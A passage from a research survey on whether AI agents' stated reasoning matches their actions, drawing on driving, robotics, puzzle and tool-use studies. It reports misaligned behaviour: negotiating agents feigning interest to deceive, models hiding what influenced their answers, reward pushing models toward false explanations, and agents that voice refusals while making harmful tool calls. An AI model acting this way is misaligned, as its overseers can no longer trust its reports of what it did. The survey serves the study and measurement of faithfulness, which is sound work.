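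Explanations produced this way scored 132.8 per cent higher for causal accuracy than free-form explanations. GPT-5 graded a sample using true-or-false questions about the decision, its causes and the link between them, and agreed with human graders 92 per cent of the time. But all of these questions concern the scene and the recorded human driver. GPT-5 wrote the explanations without access to the computation of the model that would learn from them.

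Even the reason given for a human driver's action is partly a guess. *XCoT-VLA* (2026) points out that "the same geometric motion can have different causes". It has several vision-language models propose reasons and keeps the one most consistent with the scene and the movement. This is a sensible way to find a plausible reason, but the driver may have acted for a less obvious one.

Annotating at large scale also introduces errors. *Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (2026) describes an automatically annotated collection of 978,743 robot recordings, in which the stated position of an object or gripper can jump between almost identical frames. Its developers, who also annotated the LIBERO robot tasks, reduced the damage by leaving the reasoning out of some training examples. Their finished robot model acts without writing any reasoning. As with Lampinen's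 agents, the text is mainly a way to train better actions.

### Would better labels solve the problem?

A label is the text that a model learns to reproduce for a given example. *Alpamayo-R1* shows how much the accuracy of labels can be improved. Accurate labels alone do not make the agent's explanations faithful, and a thought experiment shows why.

*GABRIL* (2025) describes a car that learns from recordings in which a brake indicator is visible on the dashboard. The human brakes because the traffic light is red, but the indicator is lit whenever the car is braking, so a model may learn to brake when it sees the indicator. Suppose one model learns to respond to the traffic light and another to the indicator, and both do well on the recordings. Both train on the label "braking because the light is red" and learn to say it, although it is true only of the human and the first model. A better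 label wouldn't fix this, because both models would still receive the same one.

Ganai, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Supervised Bootstrapping of Action-Predictive Embodied Reasoning*, come closer to using information from the agent. They treat the reasoning behind a physical action as something nobody observes and no authority can check. They train a model both to reason before acting and to explain a known action in hindsight. For each recorded action a in situation o, the model proposes several explanations z in hindsight, and each receives a weight:

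w(z) = p(z, a | o) / q(z | o, a)

The weight's numerator is the probability that the model, without being given the action, would produce both this reasoning and the expert's action. The denominator is the probability that it would produce this reasoning when given the action. Reasoning therefore gets a high weight if it helps to predict the action, and a low one if the model is likely to produce it only when given the action. Ganai and colleagues sample explanations according to these weights and train a new model on them. This raised success at robot manipulation by 28 per cent over models that reasoned about everything available.

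The weights contain information about a model's computation, but they measure how well text predicts the expert's action. They also come from the first model, while the selected explanations are used to train a new model, starting from the original vision-language model. The new model may use the text differently or ignore it.

Tests of trained driving models also suggest that good language does not lead to matching behaviour. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) tested 13 models on questions about causes in traffic and on how their paths changed under hypothetical conditions, and found no correlation between language and action across the models. Manalu and colleagues found that the paths of some models, including the Alpamayo models, responded only weakly to edited reasoning, even though the Alpamayo models were trained with careful labels.

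A good reply to this is that an agent that truly imitates an expert may come to share the expert's reasons. If the agent does what the expert would do both in the recorded scenes and in altered ones, with the pedestrian erased or the light turned green, then the same factors change both their decisions. A label that correctly explains the expert's decision would then also correctly explain the agent's, even if the two work very differently inside.

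But an agent that learns to imitate an expert from recordings may not match the expert when the scene is altered. The agent has to be able to observe what the expert relied on. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) discusses cases where the expert brakes for a hazard the learner can't see, and the learner comes to rely on the brake indicator instead. The recordings must also include situations that separate the real cause from whatever usually accompanies it. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) showed that giving an imitator more information can make it perform worse, and identified the right causes by letting the imitator act in the environment or by querying the expert. *GABRIL* uses recordings of the expert's gaze as further evidence of what the expert relied on.

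The label must also correctly state the expert's reasons, which it may not if a bystander or another model wrote it. The agent must also keep imitating the expert. If reinforcement learning rewards it for something else, such as fewer collisions, it may act for different reasons while still giving the explanations it learned earlier.

Where these conditions hold, good labels can provide disclosure, though not dependence. But to find out whether they hold, a researcher has to alter the scene and see what this particular agent does. The researcher could then take the labels from those results.

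## Why joint training does not tie the explanation to the action

Joint training usually scores the explanation and the action against separate labels. A model can score well on both even when its explanation and its action depend on different things in the scene. Reinforcement learning does not reliably fix this, because the usual reward depends only on the action.

### Two scores added together

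Training adjusts a model to reduce a number called the loss. For a model that writes its explanation first, the loss is usually a weighted sum of a text term and an action term, like the one Hu and Clune used:

L = −λ₁ log p(z* | o) − λ₂ log p(a* | o, z*)

Here z* is the explanation in the training example, a* is the recorded action, and λ₁ and λ₂ are the weights. *Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained a robot model with a loss of this form. *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) used an early version for agents that negotiate in English, with one term for the dialogue and another for the final deal.

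The text term compares the model's words with the label's words, and the action term compares the model's action with the recorded one, so neither compares the model's explanation with its own action. The action term also takes the label's explanation as input, rather than the one the model would have written. As Wu and colleagues point out, this loss does not optimise agreement between explanation and action, so a robot may write down one step and carry out another.

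Accuracy produces some agreement between the words and the action. Suppose the words and actions in the labels always match, and the model gets the words right in a share t of scenes and the action right in a share s. Both are then right, and therefore agree, in at least t + s − 1 of the scenes. If each output is right 95 per cent of the time, they agree at least 90 per cent of the time. In unfamiliar scenes, where each might be right only 70 per cent of the time, the guaranteed minimum falls to 40 per cent. Even perfect accuracy would not guarantee dependence or disclosure, because the model can produce the right words and the right action through separate processes.

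### Braking for the brake lights

An invented example shows that a high score is little evidence that the explanation is true to the action. Of 1,000 recorded scenes, 500 require a stop, and a pedestrian is present in exactly those 500. The car ahead has its brake lights on in 490 of them and in 10 of the other 500. The agent's action head brakes whenever it detects the lights, while its text head detects pedestrians perfectly.

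| Scene | Number | What the agent writes | What the car does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian, lights on | 490 | "Stopping for the pedestrian" | Stops |
| Pedestrian, lights off | 10 | "Stopping for the pedestrian" | Drives on |
| No pedestrian, lights on | 10 | "Driving on, the road is clear" | Stops |
| No pedestrian, lights off | 490 | "Driving on, the road is clear" | Drives on |

The agent acts correctly 98 per cent of the time, and its text is right every time. But if a researcher erases the pedestrian from the 490 scenes in the top row and leaves the lights on, the car still stops in all 490. The explanation correctly described the scene and the human driver's reason for stopping, but not the agent's. The ten scenes in the second row are dangerous because the car announces a stop and then drives at the pedestrian.

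The action loss favours using the pedestrian over the brake lights to some extent. An agent that guesses has an average action loss of 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2), one that uses the lights can reach 0.098, and one that uses the pedestrian can reach 0. But the lights alone provide 86 per cent of the possible improvement, and the two rules differ in only 20 scenes in 1,000. If brake lights are easier to detect than pedestrians, training may end before the agent switches to using the pedestrian. If the lights had been on in exactly the scenes that required a stop, both rules would have had the same loss.

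Training the text head might indirectly help the model choose actions. Learning to write about pedestrians puts information about them into the shared memory, as learning to explain did for Lampinen's agents, and the action head could use that information. A model that writes before it acts could also base its decision to stop on its own text. But the loss doesn't require the model to do either.

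De Haan and colleagues discuss an experiment in which Wang and colleagues trained two imitators to drive in a realistic video game. One imitator also received the car's past path. It predicted the recorded driving better than the other (a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989, where lower is better). But when it drove, it had more collisions (6.49 against 3.38) and needed more interventions (2.94 against 1.30), though results varied widely. Past movements usually predict the next one, so an imitator can copy them without responding to the road.

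### Driving models that do not need their reasoning

Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, tested whether driving models take this kind of shortcut. They built DriveMind, a dataset of about 50,000 real driving scenes. It separates the camera images, the written reasoning, and a text description of the car's speed, past path and route, so that researchers can remove one at a time. GPT-4.1 wrote the reasoning after receiving accurate data about the scene and the path the human driver then took.

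Song and colleagues then trained separate copies of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open vision-language model, on different combinations. They tested each copy on 200 scenes from each of 14 types. The open-loop score compares the planned path with the human's, and the closed-loop score comes from a simulation in which the car follows its own plans. Both scores are out of 100, and the results below are for three seconds ahead.

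| What the model had | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images, motion and route data, reasoning | 92.56 | 92.38 | 2.15% |
| Images, motion and route data | 92.58 | 92.60 | 2.55% |
| Motion and route data only | 92.92 | 92.54 | 2.45% |
| Images and reasoning | 54.56 | 79.19 | 6.58% |

Training the model to reason or letting it see the road made almost no difference to its driving, but removing the motion and route data made its driving much worse. From results like these, Song and colleagues proposed the Reasoning-Planning Decoupling Hypothesis, which holds that such models plan mainly from data about their own motion and that their reasoning is a by-product of training rather than a cause of the plan.

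Manalu and colleagues correctly object that the table compares separately trained models, so it cannot show whether any one of them uses its reasoning. But Song and colleagues also tested a single model directly. They replaced the decision in its reasoning with an incompatible one from another scene and let it continue to the plan. Its scores hardly changed (92.39 and 92.17). Song and colleagues don't report how far each path shifted, but a car that followed the wrong decisions would surely have scored worse.

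Another test shows that the model was using the car's past path instead. Song and colleagues mirrored the sideways part of that path, so that a drift to the left became a drift to the right, but did not change the images. The planned manoeuvre reversed direction. In every output they inspected, the reasoning still described the correct manoeuvre for the scene, while the plan followed the mirrored path.

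Their measurements of attention, which indicate how strongly a model draws on each part of its input, are less convincing. While producing the plan, the model's final layer gave 27 per cent of its attention to the motion and route data and under 2 per cent to the images, but it also gave 19 per cent to the reasoning. Attention does not show how much the content of the reasoning affects the plan.

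The main limitation is that the driving test gives reasoning little chance to help. Over three seconds, a car can usually do well by continuing as it was, which is why a model with no images scored 92.92. So the hypothesis is well supported for these models and this data, but it might not hold for a model trained mostly on scenes where the right move depends on something that has just appeared.

### Text gets ahead of control

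Brake lights and past paths are problems with the data. The explanation and the action can also stop matching because the model learns one faster than the other. A robot model usually starts as a vision-language model that can already write sensible sentences about a kitchen, but it has to learn almost everything about moving an arm. In the experiments by Wu and colleagues, the text plans were 100 per cent accurate on one set of familiar tasks. Most failures there came from the robot not carrying out the plan, so an engineer who checked only the text would think the robot was nearly perfect.

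Text and action also compete for the model's shared parameters. One cause, described in *DualVLA* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), is that robots repeat a few movements such as grasping and placing, so almost identical reasoning accompanies long stretches of a recording. If each moment has, for example, 40 tokens of reasoning and 7 of action, and every token counts equally, 85 per cent of the terms in the loss concern text. The model can reduce its loss by memorising stock phrases while learning little about movement. In the paper's robot simulations, a model specialised for action succeeded 56.0 per cent of the time, and a version with added reasoning succeeded 53.0 per cent of the time.

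This competition has a simple mathematical form. Let g₁ be the gradient of the text loss, meaning the direction in which a change to the shared parameters raises that loss fastest, and let g₂ be the same for the action loss. Training takes a small step of size η against both. The action loss then changes by roughly:

−η (λ₂ |g₂|² + λ₁ g₁ · g₂)

Learning to write speeds up learning to act when the two gradients point in similar directions (g₁ · g₂ is positive) and slows it down when they conflict (g₁ · g₂ is negative). *ATI-VLA* (2026) measured this kind of conflict in robot models, but between acting and predicting the future rather than writing, and found an average cosine similarity of −0.29. With equal weights and gradients of equal length, this conflict would cancel 29 per cent of the improvement in action. If the other task's gradient were four times as long, the action loss would rise.

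Learning to act can also damage a model's language skills. *Actions as Language* (2025) reports that training on robot data often weakens a model's reasoning and understanding of images. One remedy, used in *DM0* (2026), is to block the gradient that would flow from the part that generates movements into the language model. That protects the model's language skills but doesn't make its text describe the movements.

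### What task reward does to the words

Reinforcement learning may connect words to actions better, but only if the action already uses the text. In that case, a model that reasons well should act well and earn more reward.

Suppose a model writes an explanation z and then chooses an action a, and the reward R(a, o) depends only on the action and the scene. Let Q(o, z) be the average reward the model earns in scene o after writing z:

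Q(o, z) = Σₐ p(a | z, o) R(a, o)

Policy-gradient training, the usual kind of reinforcement learning for language models, makes each output more likely in proportion to the reward that followed it. For a given scene, the expected change to the parameters that produce the text is proportional to:

Σ_z p(z | o) Q(o, z) ∇ log p(z | o)

If the action ignores the text, Q is the same for every explanation and can move outside the sum. Since p ∇ log p equals ∇p, the expression reduces to Q(o) times the gradient of Σ_z p(z | o). That sum is always 1, so its gradient is zero, and on average the reward does not make any explanation more or less likely.

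In an invented example, a pedestrian is ahead, and the model writes "pedestrian ahead" 90 per cent of the time and "truck ahead" 10 per cent. Its average reward is 0.8 whichever it writes. Each time it writes "truck ahead", training raises its preference for "truck ahead" by 0.9 times the reward. Each time it writes "pedestrian ahead", training lowers its preference for "truck ahead" by 0.1 times the reward. The average change in that preference is 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.9 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1, which is zero.

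Training can still change the explanation's wording without making it truer to the agent's behaviour. Because training uses a limited number of runs, a sentence that happens to accompany a few good actions becomes more likely. The explanation and the action also share parameters, so improving the action can alter the wording.

If the action does depend on the text, training reinforces whichever words lead to better actions. Suppose the car brakes late after "pedestrian ahead" and earns 0.6 on average, but brakes promptly after "truck ahead" and earns 0.9. The average push towards "truck ahead" is now 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.1, or 0.027. Training will make the model write about a truck that isn't there. The explanation is then false, even though the action depends on the text and the car brakes as the text implies.

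True descriptions often help, especially when the model has learned from human examples what to do after reading them, and the reward favours them for as long as they are useful. Lewis and colleagues found a case where the truth was not useful. They rewarded negotiating agents only for the value of the items the agents obtained. Some agents, though not designed to deceive, pretended to want an item that was worth nothing to them so that they could later give it up as a concession.

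### Does rewarding outcomes make models use their reasoning?

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, using language models that solve puzzles, where the answer corresponds to the action. They trained the models with reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer, and measured the reasoning in two ways before and after training.

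Their causal importance score measures dependence. They cut the reasoning off after its first k tokens, force the model to answer, and record the probability p_k that it gives the answer it reached with the full reasoning of T tokens. They compare this with p_T, the probability after the full reasoning, and average over every cut:

CIR = (1/T) Σₖ JS(p_k, p_T)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of difference that is zero when the two probabilities are equal. A score near zero means the model's answer was fixed before it began to write.

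The sufficiency score measures whether the reasoning is complete enough for someone else to follow. A second model, GPT-4o-mini, receives the reasoning with the answer removed, once with the question and once without. The score is 1 if it reaches the same answer both times and 0 otherwise. Reasoning can pass with steps missing, so the test is lenient.

Across 40 kinds of puzzle, training Qwen2.5-3B this way lowered causal importance on 19 and sufficiency on 17, and causal importance ended below 0.1 on 18. Where both scores ended below 0.15, models trained to answer immediately did about as well, with an average difference of 5 percentage points. Where either score stayed high, training with reasoning gave an advantage of 18 points. So the reasoning helped on some puzzles and merely accompanied the answer on others, and the reward did not depend on which. Both scores rose reliably only on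 puzzles where accuracy improved by more than 50 points.

Puzzles that began with higher scores tended to end with higher ones (rank correlations of 0.40 for causal importance and 0.62 for sufficiency). The gradient argument may explain this. If the answer does not depend on the reasoning, the reward does nothing to make the reasoning more informative. While the reasoning is uninformative, the model gains little by learning to use it, so a model that starts in this state can stay there.

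Another of Yu and colleagues' experiments fits this account. On eight puzzles with scores near zero, they first trained the model to imitate reasoning written by a stronger model, OpenAI's o3-mini, without showing it the answers, and then applied the same reward as before. Causal importance ended at about 0.4 with 64 examples, compared with about 0.05 with none, and accuracy also improved. Adding either score to the reward also raised the scores without any examples.

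However, rewarding dependence directly can fail to make explanations more faithful. *Why2Speak* (2026) tried it on a policy that can decline to act, and found that faithfulness hardly differed from that of the original model or a model rewarded only for accuracy. The suggested reason is that a model can learn to need some text in the reasoning space without using what the text says. Cutting reasoning short, as the causal importance score does, might also fail to distinguish needing the text from using its content. *Why2Speak* also reports that three runs with the same reward differed more from one another than runs with different rewards did, so comparing single runs can be misleading.

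Other studies of language models report similar results. *FaithRL* (2026) found that GRPO, a common training method that scores each output relative to others for the same input, did not meaningfully increase the share of faithful reasoning steps. *RFEval* (2026) reports that this kind of training can make reasoning less faithful, and that a correct answer is neither necessary nor sufficient for faithful reasoning.

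Song and colleagues also applied GRPO to their driving model, with rewards for position, speed and output format, none of which depend on whether the reasoning matches the path. The model's scores fell slightly, to 92.25 and 91.74. When they applied GRPO to the original model without first training it on examples, it scored 77.84 and 84.51 with the motion and route data, but only 27.84 and 55.44 without them. They conclude that the reward strengthened the shortcut, which seems right, since using data about position and speed is the quickest way to get a reward for position and speed.

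Results on disclosure are more encouraging. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) tested whether models say when a cue in an exam question has influenced their answer. DeepSeek-R1, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning, did so 59 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for a DeepSeek model without that training. Rewarding correct answers does not specifically reward such admissions. They may be a side effect of longer reasoning that works through more of the prompt, in which case further training could remove them. R1 still left out the cue's influence in the other 41 per cent of cases, a problem also studied in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025).

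### When the words drift

Reward can change what a model's words mean as well as which words it uses. Researchers call this language drift, and they studied it in small agents well before current reasoning models. Lewis and colleagues found that when two negotiating agents both learned from reward, their messages diverged from human language. To limit this, the researchers kept one agent fixed and trained the other to imitate human dialogues for one round after every four rounds of reinforcement learning.

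Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, measured the effect with a chain of two translators. The first turned French into English, and the second turned that English into German. The reward depended only on the German. They scored both translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100. Training raised the German score from 16.30 to 24.51 but lowered the English score from 27.18 to 12.38, because the English had become a code that suited the second translator.

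The usual remedy is a penalty for moving away from ordinary language. Lee and colleagues rewarded the first translator for English to which a separate language model assigned high probability, which brought the English score back up to 21.63. But fluent English can still have the wrong meaning. They illustrate this with a translator that conveys "2 elephants and 1 lion" by writing "democracy is a political system". Adding a reward for English that matched a picture of the scene raised the score to 23.65, still below its starting value.

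*Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020) tested a speaker agent's descriptions on people. The speaker described one of two similar pictures, and a listener had to pick the right one. The speaker first learned to write captions, then learned from the success of a listener agent training alongside it, with or without a constraint to stay close to its original captions.

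| How the speaker learned | Success with its training partner | Success with people |
|---|---|---|
| Captions only | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Captions, then reward | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| Captions, then reward with an anchor | 0.79 | 0.69 |

The anchor made the speaker easier for people to understand but somewhat less successful with its partner. People still did better with the speaker that had never received a reward.

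Lazaridou and colleagues distinguish three kinds of drift. In structural drift the sentences stop being grammatical, in semantic drift they stop describing the picture, and in pragmatic drift the listener takes them to mean something that a person would not. To isolate pragmatic drift, they made the speaker choose from captions that people had written for the correct picture, so every message was fluent and true. When both agents' vision systems also learned from the reward, the partner picked the correct picture 96 per cent of the time and human listeners 88 per cent. In one game the speaker chose "Mike has a hat", which was true of both pictures, but the partner still picked correctly, apparently because the two agents had developed a private meaning for the sentence.

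The part of an agent that writes the explanation also trains together with the part that chooses the action, so the two could develop private meanings in the same way. Siegel and colleagues' worry about drift therefore applies even to explanations that are fluent and true.

Anchors are still common. The GRPO objective that Song and colleagues used includes one, and its usual form is to maximise:

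average reward − β KL(p, p₀)

Here p₀ is the original model, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which grows as the new model's outputs become less like the original's, and β is the strength of the anchor. If the part that chooses the action stays fixed, the best the text can do under this objective is:

p(z | o) ∝ p₀(z | o) exp(Q(o, z) / β)

When the action ignores the text, Q is the same for every z and the formula returns the original wording. When the action uses the text, the result depends on β. In the truck example, the original model wrote the false sentence "truck ahead" 10 per cent of the time, and doing so earned 0.3 more. That share rises to 13 per cent with β at 1 and to 69 per cent with β at 0.1. A strong anchor (a high β) therefore keeps the explanations readable, but it also limits useful changes. It keeps them close to those of a model that learned its explanations from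 other people's reasons, so they can remain as unfaithful as they were at the start.

### When joint training helps both skills

Training on words and actions together can still improve the actions. In *VLAFlow*, Xia, Li and colleagues (2026) compared robot models that had the same design and were trained on the same recordings, about 5,000 hours in all. Some learned only to predict movements, while others also learned to describe them in text, with a weight of 0.1 on the text term. The text training raised success from 68.8 to 72.3 per cent on a test with altered cameras, lighting and layouts. On two simulated tests with another robot, success rose from 68.2 to 74.6 per cent and from 55.5 to 59.2 per cent. With a third robot, the text training made no real difference (65.9 against 65.6 per cent).

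On the two tests with the second robot, a model that skipped this stage of training did slightly better still, at 75.7 and 60.4 per cent, so the gain there came mostly from the text preventing the robot recordings from doing harm. Xia and colleagues dropped the text term for the final stage of training, and the finished robots write no explanations.

Fang and colleagues kept the explanations and improved both the actions and the reasoning. They removed repetitive reasoning from the training data, and used the specialised model as a teacher for actions and the reasoning model as a teacher for text. The success rate rose from 53.0 to 61.0 per cent, above the specialised model's 56.0. Scores from GPT-4o, used as a judge, rose from 72.3 to 74.0 out of 100 for the quality of the reasoning, and from 43.3 to 51.0 for how well the movements matched the reasoning.

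Agreement therefore improved even though no part of the loss rewarded it, probably because the robot got better at doing what its reasoning already described. But the agreement score is still far below the reasoning score, and agreement is not evidence that the action depends on the reasoning.

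## What a mismatch looks like and how it is measured

An agent's words and its action can fail to match in four ways. The words may contradict the action, or they may agree with it without having influenced it. They may leave out something that caused the action, or be so vague that almost any action would fit them. No single test detects all four, and a model can do well on one test and badly on another.

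### Four kinds of mismatch

A contradiction occurs when an agent's explanation and action disagree, so a record of both is often enough to find one. Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, collected 150 explanations from Alpamayo-1.5, each with the path that followed it. One path turned left into the kerb, although the model had stated a different manoeuvre.

An explanation can agree with an action even when its meaning has no effect on that action, which is a failure of dependence. *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found this in ORION, tested in the CARLA driving simulator. ORION's stated intention to speed up, hold its speed or slow down matched its driving better than the Alpamayo models' did. The researchers then inserted reasoning from a moment when ORION had braked into every step of a drive on an empty road. This shortened the distance the model planned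 to cover in the next three seconds at 81.9 per cent of steps, with an average change of 0.44 metres. Shuffling the words into nonsense had almost the same effect (81.4 per cent of steps and 0.43 metres), and repeating the single word "depicts" had a larger one (90.4 per cent and 0.85 metres). The text therefore affected the planned path, but apparently not through its meaning.

An explanation can mismatch behaviour by omitting a factor that influenced it. In Mayne and colleagues' driving dilemma, GPT-5.2's answer depended on whether the people in the car's path were men or women, but its explanation cited a different reason. The explanation that mentioned pedestrians when the car had braked for brake lights had the same fault.

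Vague explanations are harder to classify because they may not commit the agent to anything a researcher can check. In one of Yu and colleagues' cases, Alpamayo-1.5 wrote that it would keep its distance from a slow vehicle ahead, but its path had the car speeding up from 9.3 to 10.2 metres per second. Human annotators still judged the explanation and the path consistent. A car can speed up and keep a safe distance if the gap is large enough, but the path alone does not show how large the gap is.

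Lenient scoring can hide vagueness. Because phrases such as "maintain speed" are ambiguous, Nguyen and colleagues assigned a set of plausible actions to each explanation and another to the driving, and counted a match if the two sets overlapped. When Alpamayo-R1 was moving at 2 to 4 metres per second, it held its speed in all 2,417 of the one-metre stretches they examined, although it had written that it should speed up in 1,357 of them and slow down in the other 1,060. Any match in those stretches therefore came from the overlap between the sets.

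An explanation can fit the action and still be false, so Yu and colleagues first checked whether each explanation was true to the scene, safe to follow and coherent. A third failed, mostly because they described something the camera images did not support. Of the 100 that passed, 26 came with a path that did not carry out the stated manoeuvre.

### Agents that refuse and then act

Text agents act by calling tools, which are functions that change a file, send a message or update a record. A refusal and a tool call can appear in the same session, so contradictions are easy to look for. *Lumen-bench* (Bonás, Laitz and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 language models on clearly unethical workplace requests in five languages and gave them 21 ordinary tools that returned simulated results. In 16,822 of 194,400 trials, the model made a substantive call, meaning one that could change something and included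 a non-trivial argument.

A judge model, OpenAI's o4-mini, then compared each model's final message with its calls. In 8.57 per cent of the substantive cases, the model made a harmful call but refused or raised an ethical objection in its final message. Bonás and colleagues call this the say-do gap. The rate varied greatly between models.

| Model | Substantive calls | Share with a say-do gap |
|---|---|---|
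| Llama-4-Scout | 272 | 50.37% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,603 | 37.55% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2,246 | 8.95% |
| Qwen3-14B | 3,036 | 4.08% |
| GPT-4.1 | 97 | 1.03% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 34 | 0.00% |

Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 made no substantive calls, so they have no rate. The say-do cases are about 0.7 per cent of all trials. In most of the substantive cases (86.19 per cent), the model carried out the request and its words matched what it did. A low rate is not a sign of safety, because Qwen3-14B has a fairly low rate but made more substantive calls than any other model.

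The figure of 8.57 per cent is also uncertain. One author labelled 83 Portuguese cases by hand and found that a third of those o4-mini had put in the say-do category did not belong there. Correcting for o4-mini's errors raises the estimate to 12.89 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from about 5 to 24 per cent. This correction assumes that o4-mini makes the same errors in every language. When the researchers replayed the calls in a simulated company, 69.26 per cent of the say-do cases changed its records or settings.

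Because o4-mini read only the final message and the calls, the objection may have come after the call. The test therefore measures agreement between the message and the calls, and cannot show that a model acted against a decision it had already stated. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) first asked three open-weight models how they would handle a conflict between company policy and pressure to break it, then presented such a conflict and challenged the model's choice. Across 5,760 runs, every model committed itself to full compliance, but their decisions under pressure differed, so the commitments don't help an operator choose between the models.

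A model can also raise a consideration in its reasoning and leave it out of its reply. Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, asked models which of ten values, such as security or achievement, they would encourage when advising someone, and then had them write the advice. In three of four models, the advice matched the stated values less well when the model reasoned first. With GPT-4o, the match fell from 0.453 to 0.415 on a scale where 1 is perfect and random labels score about 0.30. With Gemini 3 Flash, it rose slightly. GPT-4o often mentioned power or achievement in its reasoning but not in its advice. Such an omission can be reasonable, because a good adviser may consider a value and decide that something else outweighs it.

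### Correct reasoning, different action

When the reasoning is a calculation, researchers can check whether it is right and whether the agent acts on it. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) had Google's Gemma2 27B play a game with several buttons, each paying an uncertain reward. They asked it to use a standard method, the upper confidence bound, and to act on the result. This method scores each button by its average reward so far plus a bonus, which is larger for buttons the agent has seldom pressed. The agent should press any untried button first, and otherwise the one with the highest score.

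Schmied and colleagues counted a rationale as correct if it gave the highest score to the right button, and 87 per cent did. They called an action optimal if it pressed that button, and greedy if it pressed the best of the buttons already tried. When the rationale was correct, the model took the greedy action 58 per cent of the time and the optimal one 21 per cent. (Their introduction gives 64 per cent for the greedy share.)

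Under these definitions, if the highest-scoring button is one the agent has already tried, the greedy action and the optimal action are the same, and it counts as optimal. Every greedy error must therefore be a case where the calculation favoured an untried button and the model pressed one it had already tried. Consistent with this, when every button was tried at the start in another of their experiments, Gemma2 27B did almost as well as the method itself. The model therefore seems to have avoided untried buttons, a tendency its rationale did not mention, rather than being generally unable to act on its reasoning. Gemma2 dates from 2024, and this result may not hold for stronger models.

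*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tries to measure this kind of failure in an agent that moves through a grid. The agent, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. At each step it received the entire nine-by-nine grid as text, wrote a reasoning trace and moved one square.

The researchers estimated what the agent believed about its situation by training small networks, called probes, to decode its position and other facts from its internal state. They estimated how much it valued each situation from the moves it tended to make. If b is the decoded belief and g(s, a) is the value of where action a leads from situation s, the belief-action gap for the chosen action a is:

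R = maxₐ′ E_b[g(s, a′)] − E_b[g(s, a)]

E_b is the average over the situations the belief allows. R is zero when the agent takes the best action given its belief. In an example Okcu and colleagues constructed, moving right is worth 2.47 on average and moving up is worth 3.95, so an agent that moves right has a gap of 1.48.

Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.467 when the agent had to answer at once and 0.268 after it had reasoned. The decoded beliefs became less accurate after reasoning, so the improvement did not come from more accurate beliefs about the grid. But these numbers depend on rough estimates. After reasoning, the inferred values predicted only 45.2 per cent of the agent's moves in situations not used for fitting, compared with 25 per cent for guessing among four moves.

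Okcu and colleagues also describe three cases in which the agent walked into a wall but, when asked about the same grid, correctly answered that the way was blocked. They point out that the question required a separate run, so the agent may not have used that information when it chose its move.

### Changing the grid agent's reasoning

Okcu and colleagues tested whether an agent's choice of move depends on its written reasoning by cutting the reasoning trace off at various points and forcing the agent to choose. Its preferred move typically settled about halfway through the trace. The agent stated its final choice in the trace in 753 decisions, and in all but one of these its preference had already settled, typically 523 tokens earlier. Text written after the agent states its move therefore rarely changes the choice, though earlier text could still have shaped it.

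Two experiments suggest that the agent's written reasoning influenced its choice of move. In one, the researchers combined the grid from one decision with the beginning of the reasoning from another decision that had ended in a different move. The agent gave the move from the borrowed reasoning a probability of about 0.60 to 0.67, and the move that belonged to the grid only 0.13 to 0.17. The first tenth of the borrowed reasoning was enough to produce this effect. The agent mostly describes the grid early in its reasoning, so it may have relied on the borrowed description instead of the grid it was given.

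The other experiment added one sentence asserting that the agent's second choice was correct. The agent switched every time if it had given its first choice a probability below 0.7, and in 62.5 per cent of cases even when that probability was above 0.95. A neutral sentence of similar form changed the agent's first choice in only 9.6 per cent of cases.

This is strong evidence that text can redirect the agent's action, and it seems to conflict with the button game, where correct reasoning often failed to do so. The difference may be that the added sentence named a move, while Gemma2 had to turn its own calculation into a choice. An agent may be more likely to follow a recommendation in its reasoning than to act on the facts that support one. Okcu and colleagues did not test whether changing a single fact, such as the position of a wall, would have had the same effect.

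### Rewriting a driving model's reasons

A driving model's action is a path, so researchers can measure how far the path shifts when they change the text. Manalu and colleagues measured this for AutoVLA, ORION, Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo-1.5, using two sets of recorded scenes, DriveLM and NVIDIA's PhysicalAI-AV. They ran ORION on DriveLM, the Alpamayo models on PhysicalAI-AV, and AutoVLA on both.

The researchers first let the model write its own reasoning for a scene. They fed that reasoning back in unedited, with the same random seed, and recorded the resulting path as the baseline. Then they replaced the reasoning with an edited version, kept everything else the same, and recorded the path again.

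| Edit | What replaces the original text | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | Nothing | Whether the model needs text |
| Filler | Dots and line breaks of the same length | Whether the model needs meaningful text |
| Mistake | A language model's rewrite with a different decision, such as nudging left instead of right | Whether the decision matters |
| Negate | A fixed template that reverses the decision | Whether the decision matters |
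| Swap | A decision that the model wrote for another scene | Whether the decision matters |

A path may also shift because the wording is new, even when the meaning is not. Manalu and colleagues therefore had a language model paraphrase the original reasoning, and they subtracted the effect of the paraphrase. If D is the average distance between two paths (ADE), the effect of an edit in a given scene is:

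Δ = D(path after the edit, baseline path) − D(path after the paraphrase, baseline path)

For example, if a rewritten decision moves the path 0.9 metres and a paraphrase moves it 0.3 metres, the effect of the content is the difference, 0.6 metres.

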